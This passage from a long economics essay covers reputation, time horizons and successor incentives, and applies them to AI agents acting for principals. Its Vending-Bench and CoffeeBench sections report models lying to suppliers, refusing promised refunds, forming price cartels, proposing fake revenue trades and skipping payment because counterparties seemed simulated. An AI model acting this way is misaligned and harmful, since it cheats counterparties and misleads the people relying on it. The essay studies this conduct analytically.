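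| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The average rises from 32% to 66% and then to 86%. The four models in the upper half, which the study classes as reasoning models, respond more regularly than the others, and o4-mini changes almost exactly where theory predicts. GPT-4o mini ignores the discount factor, much as it ignored the ending probability in the tournaments. A partner would gain from dealing with such a model, but the model's principal might not.

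Patience made no difference to the reasoning models when nobody could learn how they had behaved. Without the public messages, all four never donated, even at a discount factor of 0.99. Refusing is then rational for a selfish donor because it doesn't reduce its later payoffs.

### When a longer future does not help

*CoopEval* found that models responded much less to the prospect of future rounds. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played with a 70%, 80% or 90% chance that each round would be followed by another. The table gives their average payoffs under three arrangements.

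| | 70% chance of another round | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same partner every round** | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| **New partners, with their recent records** | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| **New partners, with fuller histories** | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

When models kept the same partner, the chance of another round made little difference. They averaged only 1.10 in a single meeting, though, so they did respond to having a future at all. They may treat any repeated game as a reason to cooperate, without calculating how much the future is worth. Theory also allows full cooperation at all three probabilities, because they are all above this game's threshold of one half. Experienced human players, however, do respond to increases above the threshold.

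With new partners and simple records, payoffs fell as the expected length of the game increased, whereas they would be expected to rise if the models were protecting their reputations. *CoopEval* offers no firm explanation, but longer games may give cooperation more time to break down. The models cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had cooperated in the previous round, and they cheated 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just cheated. The first round, when nobody has a record, makes up about 30% of an average game at a 70% continuation probability but only 10% at 90%.

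The decline may not be robust. It was not steady when models saw fuller histories, and with simple records, average payoffs fell at both steps for only two of the six models. Each combination ran only three times. At most, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a longer future automatically makes models more careful of their reputations.

### Whose patience the experiments measure

The language models earned points or imaginary dollars that they could never spend, whereas people in laboratory games usually take home what they earn. When a model chooses $85 in a week over $31 today, it may be giving the answer that would be sensible for a person. The choice is then evidence of the financial advice the model would give, but not of whether it would give up a gain today so that its own agent account could do better next year.

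A model may also recognise the problem and repeat what it has learned about it. Cook and colleagues found signs of this in the reasoning of recent models, which referred to game theory and behavioural economics when a question resembled a well-known experiment. They compare such a model to an economics student. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of limited use in their tournaments, because the matches ended at random and included opponents that no earlier study had described. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised a winning strategy, but they may still have read that cheating is more worthwhile when the game will probably end soon.

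*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gave the models the discount factor in their instructions and told them to maximise their discounted rewards. The instructions also explained how to check for an equilibrium, by asking whether a single departure from the plan would raise the agent's total payoff, so the models didn't have to recall this method themselves. In a separate test without this explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini still donated every time. But that test used only a discount factor of 0.99, so it's unclear whether these models would have stopped donating at 0.1 without the explanation.

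Another comparison in the same study gives the clearest sign that the models were following a description. The game that the prompt called infinite stopped after 36 rounds. In a second version, the prompt announced that there would be exactly 36 rounds. Both versions had a discount factor of 0.99 and let the agents post messages. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning donated 100% of the time in the first version and never in the second. For o4-mini, the figures were 98% and 2%, while GPT-4o mini barely changed, from 99% to 96%. Both games were the same length, so the two reasoning models were responding to what the prompt told them about it.

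A discount factor in a prompt is therefore best understood as an instruction. In the experiments, some models could work out what a player with a given horizon should do and then do it, a useful skill in an agent that acts for someone else. The experiments don't show what horizon these models would adopt if nobody gave them one.

A better test would leave out the discount factor, so that the model had no instruction to follow, and use an unfamiliar game, so that it couldn't recall the standard answer. It would also let the model learn from experience how long its interactions usually last, as people do over a series of games. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested. Developers have already released successors to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models in these experiments, and the differences between Claude models suggest that a successor's patience could be quite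 different.

For now, an agent's instructions are a better guide to how it will treat a counterparty than its model's score on a patience questionnaire. If o4-mini is told that future rewards hardly count, it will probably stop cooperating, even if its principal intends to stay in business for decades.

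## When an agent inherits its principal's short horizon

If an agent follows instructions about how much the future matters, its patience depends on the person who writes them, and that person may not plan to stay long. There is a four-step argument that such an agent will be short-sighted however long its model stays in use.

1. A faithful agent values each outcome as much as its principal does.
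2. The principal stops benefiting from the agent account's reputation on leaving the job, selling the business or closing the account.
3. The agent should therefore discount the future at the principal's own rate plus the yearly chance that one of these things happens.
4. How long the model could go on running makes no difference, because whatever the account earns after that point is worth nothing to the principal.

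### A manager with two years left

Suppose a purchasing manager will leave a company in two years and earns a bonus that rises with the profit on one account. An AI agent that could run for ten years handles the account. The agent's reputation with suppliers adds 100,000 a year to profit, and the manager and the company both discount the future at 10% a year. Ten years of that added profit is worth 632,000 today, but only 181,000 of that comes from the two years before the manager leaves.

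The agent now gets a one-time chance to gain 300,000 by breaking a contract, which would ruin the account's reputation. An agent serving the company would refuse, because the breach would leave the company 332,000 worse off, but an agent serving the manager would accept, because the account would earn 119,000 more before the manager left. If the manager had six months left, the manager's agent would accept any gain above 49,000, and with one month left, any gain above about 8,000.

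If the manager could leave at any time and stays two years on average, the yearly hazard of leaving is 0.5 and the effective discount rate is 60%. The reputation is then worth 167,000 to the manager for as long as the manager stays.

The manager's known leaving date is especially harmful when the chance to cheat stays open. The agent can keep the suppliers' trust until the last week and then break the contract, so the manager benefits first from the trust and then from betraying it. Some human sellers may do this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site. However, sellers with failing businesses may also give worse service without intending to cheat anyone.

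By the same argument, an agent can be more patient than its model's lifespan would suggest. In this example, an owner who plans to keep the business for 20 years has 865,000 at stake, even if the developer replaces the model every 14 months, as long as suppliers trust each new model as much as the last. A faithful agent would protect that sum even though later models will earn most of it.

### How short-sighted principals are

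An owner who leaves early is not necessarily short-sighted. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out, shareholders who sell before an investment pays off still gain from it if the share price already reflects its value. Similarly, a manager paid in shares would want the agent to protect the account's reputation if investors could see what that reputation was worth.

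Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explains why managers may neglect investments that investors cannot see, even when nobody is fooled. One example is extra spending on looking after clients, which builds loyalty but looks like an ordinary cost in the accounts. Cutting it raises this year's earnings but lowers next year's by more. Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, so the cut also raises the share price. The manager cares about that price because, with probability π, a takeover will force the manager to sell their shares.

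Investors expect such cuts and subtract the usual amount from reported earnings, so on average they pay the right price. But a manager who made no cuts would suffer the same deduction, and so everyone keeps making them. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, managers reject any hidden investment that returns less than a hurdle rate R, given by

1 + R = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

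Here r is the discount rate and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that investors give to the latest earnings in their forecasts. The table shows R when r is 10%.

| Yearly chance of a takeover | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **5%** | 16% | 22% | 45% |
| **10%** | 22% | 34% | 83% |
| **20%** | 38% | 65% | 175% |

When α is zero, the formula is the same as Rasmusen's for combining impatience with the chance that a relationship ends. The rates in the other columns are higher because the manager also profits from misleading figures. The argument about AI agents adds only the chance of departure to the discount rate, so it can greatly understate how short-sighted a principal is. An agent that faithfully served a manager in the third row might refuse to settle a customer's complaint generously unless the goodwill returned 83% a year.

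Executives admit to this kind of behaviour. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. In the journal version, Graham et al. (2005) report that managers would rather take actions that could do long-term harm than adjust the figures in ways that accounting rules allow. An agent in charge of purchasing or customer service could carry out those actions.

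The 78% figure doesn't show how much value executives would give up. A later article by the same researchers, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), concludes that companies destroy more value by trying to hit earnings targets than recent high-profile frauds did. *Earnings Quality* (2012), by Dichev, Graham and colleagues, surveyed 169 finance chiefs of listed companies and estimated that about 20% of firms manage their earnings. The 78% and 20% figures don't necessarily conflict, since many executives may be willing to make a small sacrifice for smoother earnings while far fewer firms manipulate what they report.

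Investment data suggest the same thing. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with similar private ones, assuming that the owners of closely held private firms face less pressure for quick results. The data on private companies covered about 300,000 firm-years (one firm in one year) between 2001 and 2011, according to *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia* by Asker and Ljungqvist. Listed firms invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react most to earnings news.

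Stein's model predicts this last result, because a stronger reaction to earnings means a higher α. That makes it harder to attribute the gap to general differences between listed and unlisted firms, although the comparison cannot rule them all out. If short-termism is the cause, an agent working for a closely held firm would inherit a longer horizon than one working for a listed firm.

Other evidence suggests that markets do little harm, but it is also compatible with Stein's model. Stein discusses a 1985 study by McConnell and Muscarella, who found that share prices generally rise when firms announce more investment. The economist Michael Jensen took this to mean that rational managers have no reason to hold back investment. Stein replies that if short-sighted managers approve only exceptionally profitable projects, investors should welcome each announcement all the more. Jensen also pointed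 to young technology firms with high share prices and no profits. But α is low for such firms because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future, so Stein's model predicts little pressure on them.

Investor pressure that leads managers to cut spending is not always harmful. After leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, firms tend to reduce costs and investment. Jensen's view implies that they are cutting waste, whereas Stein suspects that they also give up some worthwhile projects, such as keeping prices low to win customers for later years. It is hard to tell from a firm's accounts which kind of cut it has made, because both raise current profit.

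### Does the agent have to share that horizon?

The argument assumes that the agent serves one principal. In the example, the agent breaks the contract because it serves the manager. If the company instead writes the instructions and tells the agent to weigh all ten years, the manager's departure should not affect its decision.

The developer is also a kind of principal, since the agent has to stay within the limits the developer sets. The developer gains nothing when a departing manager uses the agent to cheat a supplier, but it may lose sales if the supplier tells others that its model breaks contracts, and it may also be liable. A developer that expects to sell models for decades therefore has reason to forbid conduct that would suit a principal with two years left. But a rule that exists only to protect the brand would be weakest against misconduct that nobody is likely to notice or trace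 to the model.

Owners may also deliberately choose an agent more patient than they are. This would be strategic delegation, in which a player gains by handing decisions to someone with different aims, because others then respond differently. John Vickers analysed this for competing firms in 1985, as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same good at a price of 100 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 1,111. If one owner visibly rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, that manager will produce more, so the rival does best to produce less. With the best choice of reward, the first firm earns 1,250 and the rival 625. But if both owners do this, each firm earns only 800.

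Patience can serve the same purpose in bargaining. In Abreu and Gul's model, when obstinate bargainers are very rare, a manager with an effective discount rate of 60% gets about 14 out of 100 from a supplier with a rate of 10%. If the manager delegates to an agent that bargains as if its rate were 10%, the manager's share rises to 50, and at a rate of 2% it rises to 83. The manager doesn't need to become more patient, but the supplier must believe that the agent is, and it is hard to convince the supplier of this if the manager can secretly rewrite the agent's instructions.

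Delegation could also encourage honesty. Suppliers who know that the manager is leaving may stop offering good terms well before that date. If the manager visibly hands control to an agent that weighs all ten years, the suppliers have less reason to do so, and the manager benefits from their trust until the end. In exchange, the manager would give up the chance to cheat at the last moment.

An agent may instead be more short-sighted than its principal. Developers often train models on episodes, which are single, scored attempts at a task. If an episode lasts a few hours, its score cannot reflect what a disappointed customer does next month. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that tests of AI agents in shopping and customer service typically end when the task, conversation or transaction does. If training tasks also end there, even an agent that works for a patient family firm might treat each sale as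 the last. This is a conjecture, and the experiments with stated discount factors suggest that clear instructions could overcome the habit in at least some models.

### Running a business until a fixed date

The nearest thing to a test of inherited horizons is a simulated business that ends on a date the agent knows. The best-known series began with *Vending-Bench* (2025), which tested whether models could stay coherent over long periods while running a vending machine. Their performance often deteriorated.

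In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Its instructions state that the company will judge it "solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year", so goodwill that would only bring in money in the second year does not improve its result.

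Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes how three models behaved and compares them with earlier ones. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or evidently made the number up. Some of the conduct in the table comes from the arena, a version of the benchmark in which several agents compete at the same location.

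| | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | $15,515 | Never lied |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods without paying for them |
| **Claude Opus 5** | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| **Grok 4.7** | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

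In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for each soda. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented them as what a previous distributor had charged.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also cheated people it had little reason to expect to meet again. According to the website Claude World, it got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered "exclusively from you", although it had also bought from competitors, and then placed only one more order. It also promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. Its reasoning, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces from an Andon Labs talk, included "every dollar counts". In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its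 successes.

The short horizon may not be the cause of this behavior, though one might expect an agent with no future beyond December to act this way. Opus 5.5 told the lie about soda prices on day 6, with nearly the whole year ahead, and Grok 4.7 misquoted a wholesaler's price on day 303, two months before the end. An agent concerned mainly about the final date would have more reason to protect its relationships early and cheat late.

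Lack of detection may explain more of the agent's behavior than its short horizon does. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. If refusing a refund doesn't affect later sales, an agent that cares only about money will refuse it whether it has one year left or a hundred. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the end date and let customers warn each other. Andon Labs' reports don't describe such a comparison.

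The models may also have behaved worse because they recognized that everyone they dealt with was simulated. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because customers are "part of the simulation anyway". By contrast, when Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, employees talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss. That was an older model, so the contrast doesn't show that real customers make an agent generous.

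In a newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs gave three leading models real money to start five businesses each. The businesses ran for 77 hours and had to offer easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, and together they made only 12 sales, too few to tell how the models treat customers near a deadline.

#### Targets and limits

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) comes closer to Stein's problem of managers who inflate their results. Six agents run farms, roasting firms and shops for 90 simulated days and trade with one another. Their usual aim is to maximise net income, and at the end the simulation marks down unsold stock that has lost value. In a second experiment, Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasting firms a revenue target instead.

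Under the revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, while other rivals often accepted. GPT-6 Astra had never lied in the vending tests. A model's honesty under one objective is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave for a principal with a quarterly target.

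The refusals support the idea that training can stop an agent from doing whatever its principal's goal rewards. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and Claude Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. But these limits vary between models and do not match how serious the harm is. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier and proposed fixing prices. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect the misconduct. If so, they would protect the developer's brand better than they protect the agent's suppliers.

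#### Making the agent pay at once

A principal's short horizon matters less if the agent loses something immediately when it cheats. Lei and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers learned it only after paying. In one version, buyers could respond only by leaving public ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a sum they forfeit if a buyer proves the description was false.

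Suppose a seller charges 10 for a product described as high quality. A high-quality product costs 6 to make and a poor one costs 2, so a truthful sale earns 4 and a deceptive one earns 8. If the seller has staked 6 on the description and the buyer challenges it, the deceptive sale earns only 2. The buyer will challenge as long as doing so costs less than the 6 at stake. Ratings, by contrast, may appear several rounds late in this market, so a seller who deceives near the end loses no later sales.

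Lei and colleagues found that sellers misrepresented quality less when warrants were available than when only ratings restrained them. Warrants also reduced deception in an earlier experiment that paired AI sellers with human buyers. Warrants work only for claims that a buyer can easily check, such as the quality of a delivered product, and would do little against an agent that invents a price quote from a rival in a private email.

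## When a reputation outlives the one who earned it

A seller who has staked money on a description has something to lose, even if they will leave the market next month. A good reputation can also give the person who earned it something to lose, if they gain from passing it on. Firms and political parties often outlast the people who run them, and economists have worked out when their reputations still influence conduct after new people take over.

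### Two links between generations

For a reputation to still matter after the agent that earned it is replaced, two conditions have to hold. Past conduct must still be evidence of how the successor will behave, so that observers have reason to carry their beliefs over (the predictive link). Whoever decides today must also gain or lose from what the successor will earn (the incentive link).

A reputation can help customers predict a successor's work even when the person who earned it has no stake in the successor's income. Suppose a salaried chef retires and leaves behind the recipes, suppliers and kitchen staff. Diners can reasonably expect similar meals next year, but the chef will earn nothing from them and so has no financial reason to keep up standards in the last month. The opposite can happen when a portrait painter hands a studio to a daughter. The painter cares what the daughter will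 earn, but clients judge her by her own portraits, so careful work in the painter's last year does little for her.

The earlier formula for the value of a reputation, V = 1/(ρ + k(1 − θ)), assumed a perfect incentive link. If today's decision-maker collects only a fraction φ of what the successor inherits, and every successor is in the same position, it becomes

V = 1/(ρ + k(1 − φθ)).

With ρ = 0.10, two replacements a year and an inherited share of 90%, V is 3.3 if the decision-maker collects everything, 0.83 if they collect half, and 0.48 if they collect nothing. Because φ and θ multiply, a high value of one has no effect when the other is zero, so V is also 0.48 when successors inherit nothing, whatever share the decision-maker collects.

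### Organisations whose members retire

People who will all retire can still cooperate, as long as they don't all retire at once. Cremer (1986) showed in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that joining an organisation with no end date changes the incentives of members who will eventually leave.

For example, suppose an organisation has ten members who each stay for ten years. Every year the longest-serving member retires and a newcomer joins. A member who works for a year gives up 4 units of payoff and produces 10, which all ten share equally, so a member who shirks gains 3 that year. The members agree that everyone works except in their final year, and that all work stops for good if anyone shirks earlier.

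With nine people working, each member receives 9 a year, and those who work are left with 5 after subtracting 4 for their effort. Even a member in the ninth year works, because working brings 5 now and 9 next year, while shirking brings 8 now and nothing next year. If all ten retired in the same year, cooperation would unravel, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

Newcomers lose the most by shirking. If we ignore discounting, shirking leaves a first-year member 46 worse off than working would, but a ninth-year member only 6 worse off. This fits another of Cremer's results, that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

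In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved a folk theorem for such organisations. Members can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they stay and overlap for long enough. Unlike Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, this one holds even if members' payoffs cannot vary independently.

Laboratory participants make little use of these possibilities. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) used a game in which each player in an endless line chooses A or B once. The table, from the working-paper version, shows how a player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's.

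| | Next player chooses A | Next player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 50 | 15 |
| **Player chooses B** | 70 | 30 |

*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member organisations that replaced one member at a time and those that replaced both at once. If everyone makes the cooperative choice, A, until somebody chooses B, and everyone chooses B from then on, a player gets 50 by choosing A and only 30 by choosing B, but participants failed to take advantage of this. When membership overlapped, newcomers did respond to the organisation's history, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially. Like patience, staggered replacement seems to make cooperation possible but not likely.

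### A name that its owner can sell

Members in the ten-person example still stop working in their final year. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, described how reputation can matter even in the last year if the firm's name is treated as an asset that its owner can sell.

Kreps's textbook chapter *Transaction cost economics and the firm* illustrates this with a company called Honest A, Inc. Each owner runs the company for one period and then retires, and values money received in retirement at 95% of the same amount now. In each period a new customer decides whether to trust the company. If the owner honours that trust, both gain 1. If the owner abuses it, the owner gains 2 and the customer loses 1. Customers trust the company only if no owner has ever abused a customer's trust.

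Suppose the name costs 10. An owner who buys it and abuses the customer gets 2 but is left with a worthless name, for a total of 2 − 10 = −8. An owner who honours the trust gets 1 now and sells the name for 10 on retirement, which is worth 9.5 today, for a total of 1 − 10 + 9.5 = 0.5. Staying out of business yields 0. The owner therefore does best by buying the name and behaving well, even though they serve only one customer in their life.

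If the name always sells for p, honesty is worthwhile when 1 + 0.95p is at least 2, so p must be at least about 1.05. Nobody would buy the name for more than 20.

Customers learn nothing about the next owner's character from the name. They can trust that owner only because the owner will want to sell the name too, and it will sell only if later customers still care about it. One objection, raised in a 2016 summary of Kreps's essay, is that nothing supports these beliefs except each other. In another equilibrium, customers never trust anyone and the name is worthless. A known last owner is also a problem, because nobody will buy the name from them. Filipovich (2000) studied economies with a finite number of overlapping generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names does not improve conduct there and can make outcomes worse.

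An incentive link can also exist without a sale. Alesina and Spear, in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, treat a political party as a series of candidates with short horizons, whose interests conflict with the party's. Transfers between generations within the party can reduce the conflict. In Kreps's chapter, the link can work even without money, as when retired professors still take pleasure in their old department's distinction.

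### Names that change hands unseen

Honest A's customers know that owners come and go. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) instead assumes that customers cannot see a change of owner and that some sellers are better than others. Suppose that half of all sellers are good, and that customers are 90% confident that a seller with a fine record is good. If they saw the name pass to a stranger, their confidence might fall to 50%, the same as for a seller with no record, and the name would be worth nothing to whoever bought it.

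If customers can't see when a name is sold, the name keeps its value and its owner can profit from having built it up. But customers know that such sales happen. If one good name in five has just passed to a random buyer, their confidence in every good name falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. Hidden sales therefore strengthen the incentive link but weaken the predictive link, and good sellers who have kept their names lose some of their customers' confidence. This may be why *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) found that high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire but may earn less from their reputations before then.

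Tadelis also proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. If there were, customers would pay a high premium to any seller with a good name, and a bad seller could buy one and collect the premium. In a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson, inept firms find it profitable to buy an excellent reputation and deplete it, whereas competent firms are more likely to buy an average one and improve it.

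A name can keep its value even when customers see it sold, though. If owners who plan to treat customers well will pay more for a loyal clientele than owners who plan to exploit it, customers still have reason to stay after the sale.

Hidden sales have occurred among British veterinary practices. Six large groups own about 60% of the practices, according to the law firm MFMac (2026). Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reports that nearly half of pet owners did not know their vet belonged to a large chain. The competition regulator, the CMA, examined five groups that had bought independent practices. For at least three of the groups, the purchases raised average prices relative to the trend at practices that stayed independent.

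Pet owners who trusted a familiar practice were therefore relying on a record that no longer predicted what they would pay. Fewer than 40% of clinics published any prices online, so a change was easy to miss. The CMA's *Summary of final report* (2026) includes a requirement to make clear who owns each practice, and the CMA published the final order in September 2026.

### Reputations that members share

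A name may also belong to a whole group. In an example from Kreps's chapter, customers find it easier to remember that Honda makes excellent cars than to remember all of its engineers. But an engineer who slacks off gets the full benefit of working less and hardly affects Honda's reputation, so the company also needs pressure from colleagues and supervisors.

Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation explains how newcomers can suffer for what their predecessors did. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge members by their group. Suppose customers learn of a member's past cheating half the time, and hire a member with no known offence only if the chance of a hidden offence is at most 30%.

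Suppose half of the members who have cheated have a known offence. If 40% of the group have cheated, a member with no known offence has a 25% chance (0.2/0.8) of being one of them, and customers will hire that member. If 70% have cheated, the chance rises to 54%, and customers hire nobody from the group. Honest newcomers then gain nothing by staying honest, so some start to cheat and replace the offenders who retire. The group can therefore keep its bad reputation long after the people who caused it have left. A brief campaign against cheating may not help, because customers will not trust newcomers until enough of the old offenders have gone.

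Customers may even punish firms that have nothing in common but a name. One in five American banks has a name similar to another's. Izumi, Kotidis and Soto (2024) found in *Trademarks in Banking* that when a bank fails, transaction deposits fall by half a percent at banks that share its name. The failed bank's managers had no reason to consider this loss, and the customers may have confused the two banks.

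### Why some turnover keeps incentives alive

A little replacement can support good conduct when observers see only noisy signs of what an agent does, although so far it has appeared only as a threat. A reputation stops motivating its owner once observers are nearly certain about them. Bengt Holmström described this problem for managers in a 1982 paper, published in a journal in 1999. A manager works hard to seem talented while employers are unsure, but the extra effort fades as the employers become certain. If the manager's talent can change, employers have to keep watching.

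Mailath and Samuelson applied the idea to firms in their 2001 model. A competent firm can choose to make an effort, while an inept one never does. Customers can't see the firm's effort or whether another firm has secretly taken over its name. A good result is worth 1 to them, so they pay a price equal to the chance of getting one.

Suppose this chance is two thirds with effort and one third without. Customers start out 50% confident that the firm is competent, and they expect a competent firm to make the effort. The table shows their confidence after ten good results in a row and how one more result then changes it. In the right-hand column, a new firm has a 5% chance of taking over in each period and is equally likely to be competent or inept.

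| | No replacement | 5% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **After ten good results** | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| **After one more good result** | 99.95% | 95.1% |
| **After a bad result instead** | 99.8% | 88.5% |

Without replacement, customers' confidence in the firm is only 0.15 percentage points lower after a bad result than after a good one. With replacement, the gap is 6.6 points, about 45 times as large, because customers suspect that an inept firm may have taken over.

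Mailath and Samuelson proved that, with replacement, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always makes the effort, as long as effort is cheap enough. They let customers respond only to their current confidence in the firm, which rules out trigger-strategy punishments. Under the same restriction and with the probabilities above, a firm that nobody can replace never makes an effort in the only equilibrium without random choices. So a firm can benefit when its customers constantly fear that it might go bad.

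Too much turnover removes this benefit, since a firm that will probably be gone next period gains little from next period's price. The next table shows the highest cost of effort that next period's price alone would cover, as a percentage of the value of a good result. It ignores discounting and assumes the firm has the best possible record, because that is when customers react least.

| Chance of replacement each period | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
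|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest cost of effort repaid** | 0.16% | 0.68% | 1.5% | 0.86% | 0.04% |

Counting later prices as well would raise these figures, particularly where replacement is rare, so the best rate of turnover is probably below 20%.

#### Replacement by a better type

Fear of a worse successor motivates the firm in that model. In a 2012 paper, Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson found that the chance of a better successor can also preserve a reputation. If a commitment type could take over at any time, observers can never rule out that one has, so a normal firm can always start imitating one.

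Mailath and Samuelson's survey gives the resulting bound. Let λ be the chance that the firm stays in place each period, and μ the chance that a newcomer is the commitment type. While a normal firm imitates that type, customers' average prediction error per period is at most

−(1 − δ) ln((1 − λ)μ) − ln λ,

whatever the firm did before. Take the earlier example of the customised product, where customers see the firm's effort and each period of doubt adds at least 0.69 to the total error. With δ = 0.99 and μ = 1%, a 1% chance of replacement limits the average error to 0.102. Customers can then doubt the firm in at most 15% of periods, weighted by discounting, and the firm can be sure of an average payoff of at least 1.71 out of a possible 2. The guarantee is slightly lower if the chance of replacement is 0.1% (1.66) or 5% (1.63), and much lower if it is 20% (1.18).

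#### Second chances for cheats

Hidden replacement also makes it hard to punish a cheat permanently. Once a firm that has cheated behaves well again, customers start to suspect that an honest firm has replaced it. In a 2006 model by Christopher Phelan, which the survey simplifies, normal firms therefore build a reputation, exploit it and then rebuild it.

Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of being replaced each period, and half of all newcomers always make a high effort. After a firm cheats, customers see only a 2.5% chance that such a newcomer has replaced it. Four periods of high effort raise that estimate to 66%, at which point a normal firm is certain to cheat again.

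In all of these models, customers cannot see when a replacement happens. If they could, they would judge each newcomer from scratch and grow complacent again as its record lengthened.

### Evidence from firms that change their names

The clearest evidence on how much value a name carries comes from banks that changed their names for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In 1916, the names of 206 American commercial banks included "German" or a similar word. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, public hostility led nearly all of them to change their names, and by 1920 only 12 still had the old ones. In *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand*, Jaremski, Mitchener and Rieder (2026) measured the effect of these changes using the balance sheets of 24,629 banks from 1912 to 1925.

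Keeping a German name reduced a bank's deposits, assets and market share by more than 40% relative to other banks. Banks that chose a neutral name, such as "Farmers Bank", avoided 75 to 85% of this loss, and banks that chose a patriotic name, such as "American Bank", avoided all of it.

The comparison is imperfect because few banks kept their German names, and those that did chose to. But before 1917 those banks had performed much like others. Local newspapers also reported many of the name changes, so customers probably knew that the renamed bank was the same business. Their hostility seems to have been toward the German name itself, and changing it removed most of that hostility without deceiving anyone.

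Names still influence depositors. Devillard and Weill (2026), in *A Bank by Any Other Name*, studied American banks from 2001 to 2024 and found that deposits grew faster after a name change, especially when the bank had a weaker reputation or the change was larger. The effect was strongest for uninsured deposits, even though their owners have the most reason to examine the bank itself.

Firms with bad records are also the most likely to change their names. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a plumbing firm with complaints one standard deviation above average was 133% more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close.

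A business sometimes keeps its name when its owner changes. A restaurant owner in New Zealand told the Whanganui Chronicle that bad reviews from before the sale were still online and that some people had stayed away because of reviews. Smith School of Business' *Do “Under New Management” Signs Really Work?* describes studies of restaurants suggesting that signs announcing new management are likely to harm businesses that depend on new customers and whose quality is hard to judge in advance, such as fine-dining restaurants. Fast-food customers, by contrast, already know roughly what to expect.

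### What determines the inherited share

How much of a reputation passes to a successor depends first on whether observers notice the change and on how similar they expect the successor to be. Suppose a fraction v of observers notice, and those who notice keep a fraction s of their earlier trust. The inherited share is then roughly

θ = 1 − v(1 − s).

If half of a practice's customers learn of a takeover and lose all trust in its name, the new owner inherits 50% of the reputation. If everyone knows about a succession but expects the successor to behave much as the predecessor did, so that s is 0.9, the successor inherits 90%. Secrecy can raise θ for a single sale, but once observers know that hidden sales are common, they trust every name less.

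The inherited share also depends on who owns the name. A consultant who trades under their own name keeps the reputation when they leave a firm, whereas an employee who trades under the firm's name leaves it to a successor. An owner who can sell the name profits from what the successor inherits, so a larger inherited share gives them more reason to protect it, but it makes no difference to a salaried manager who leaves at the next replacement.

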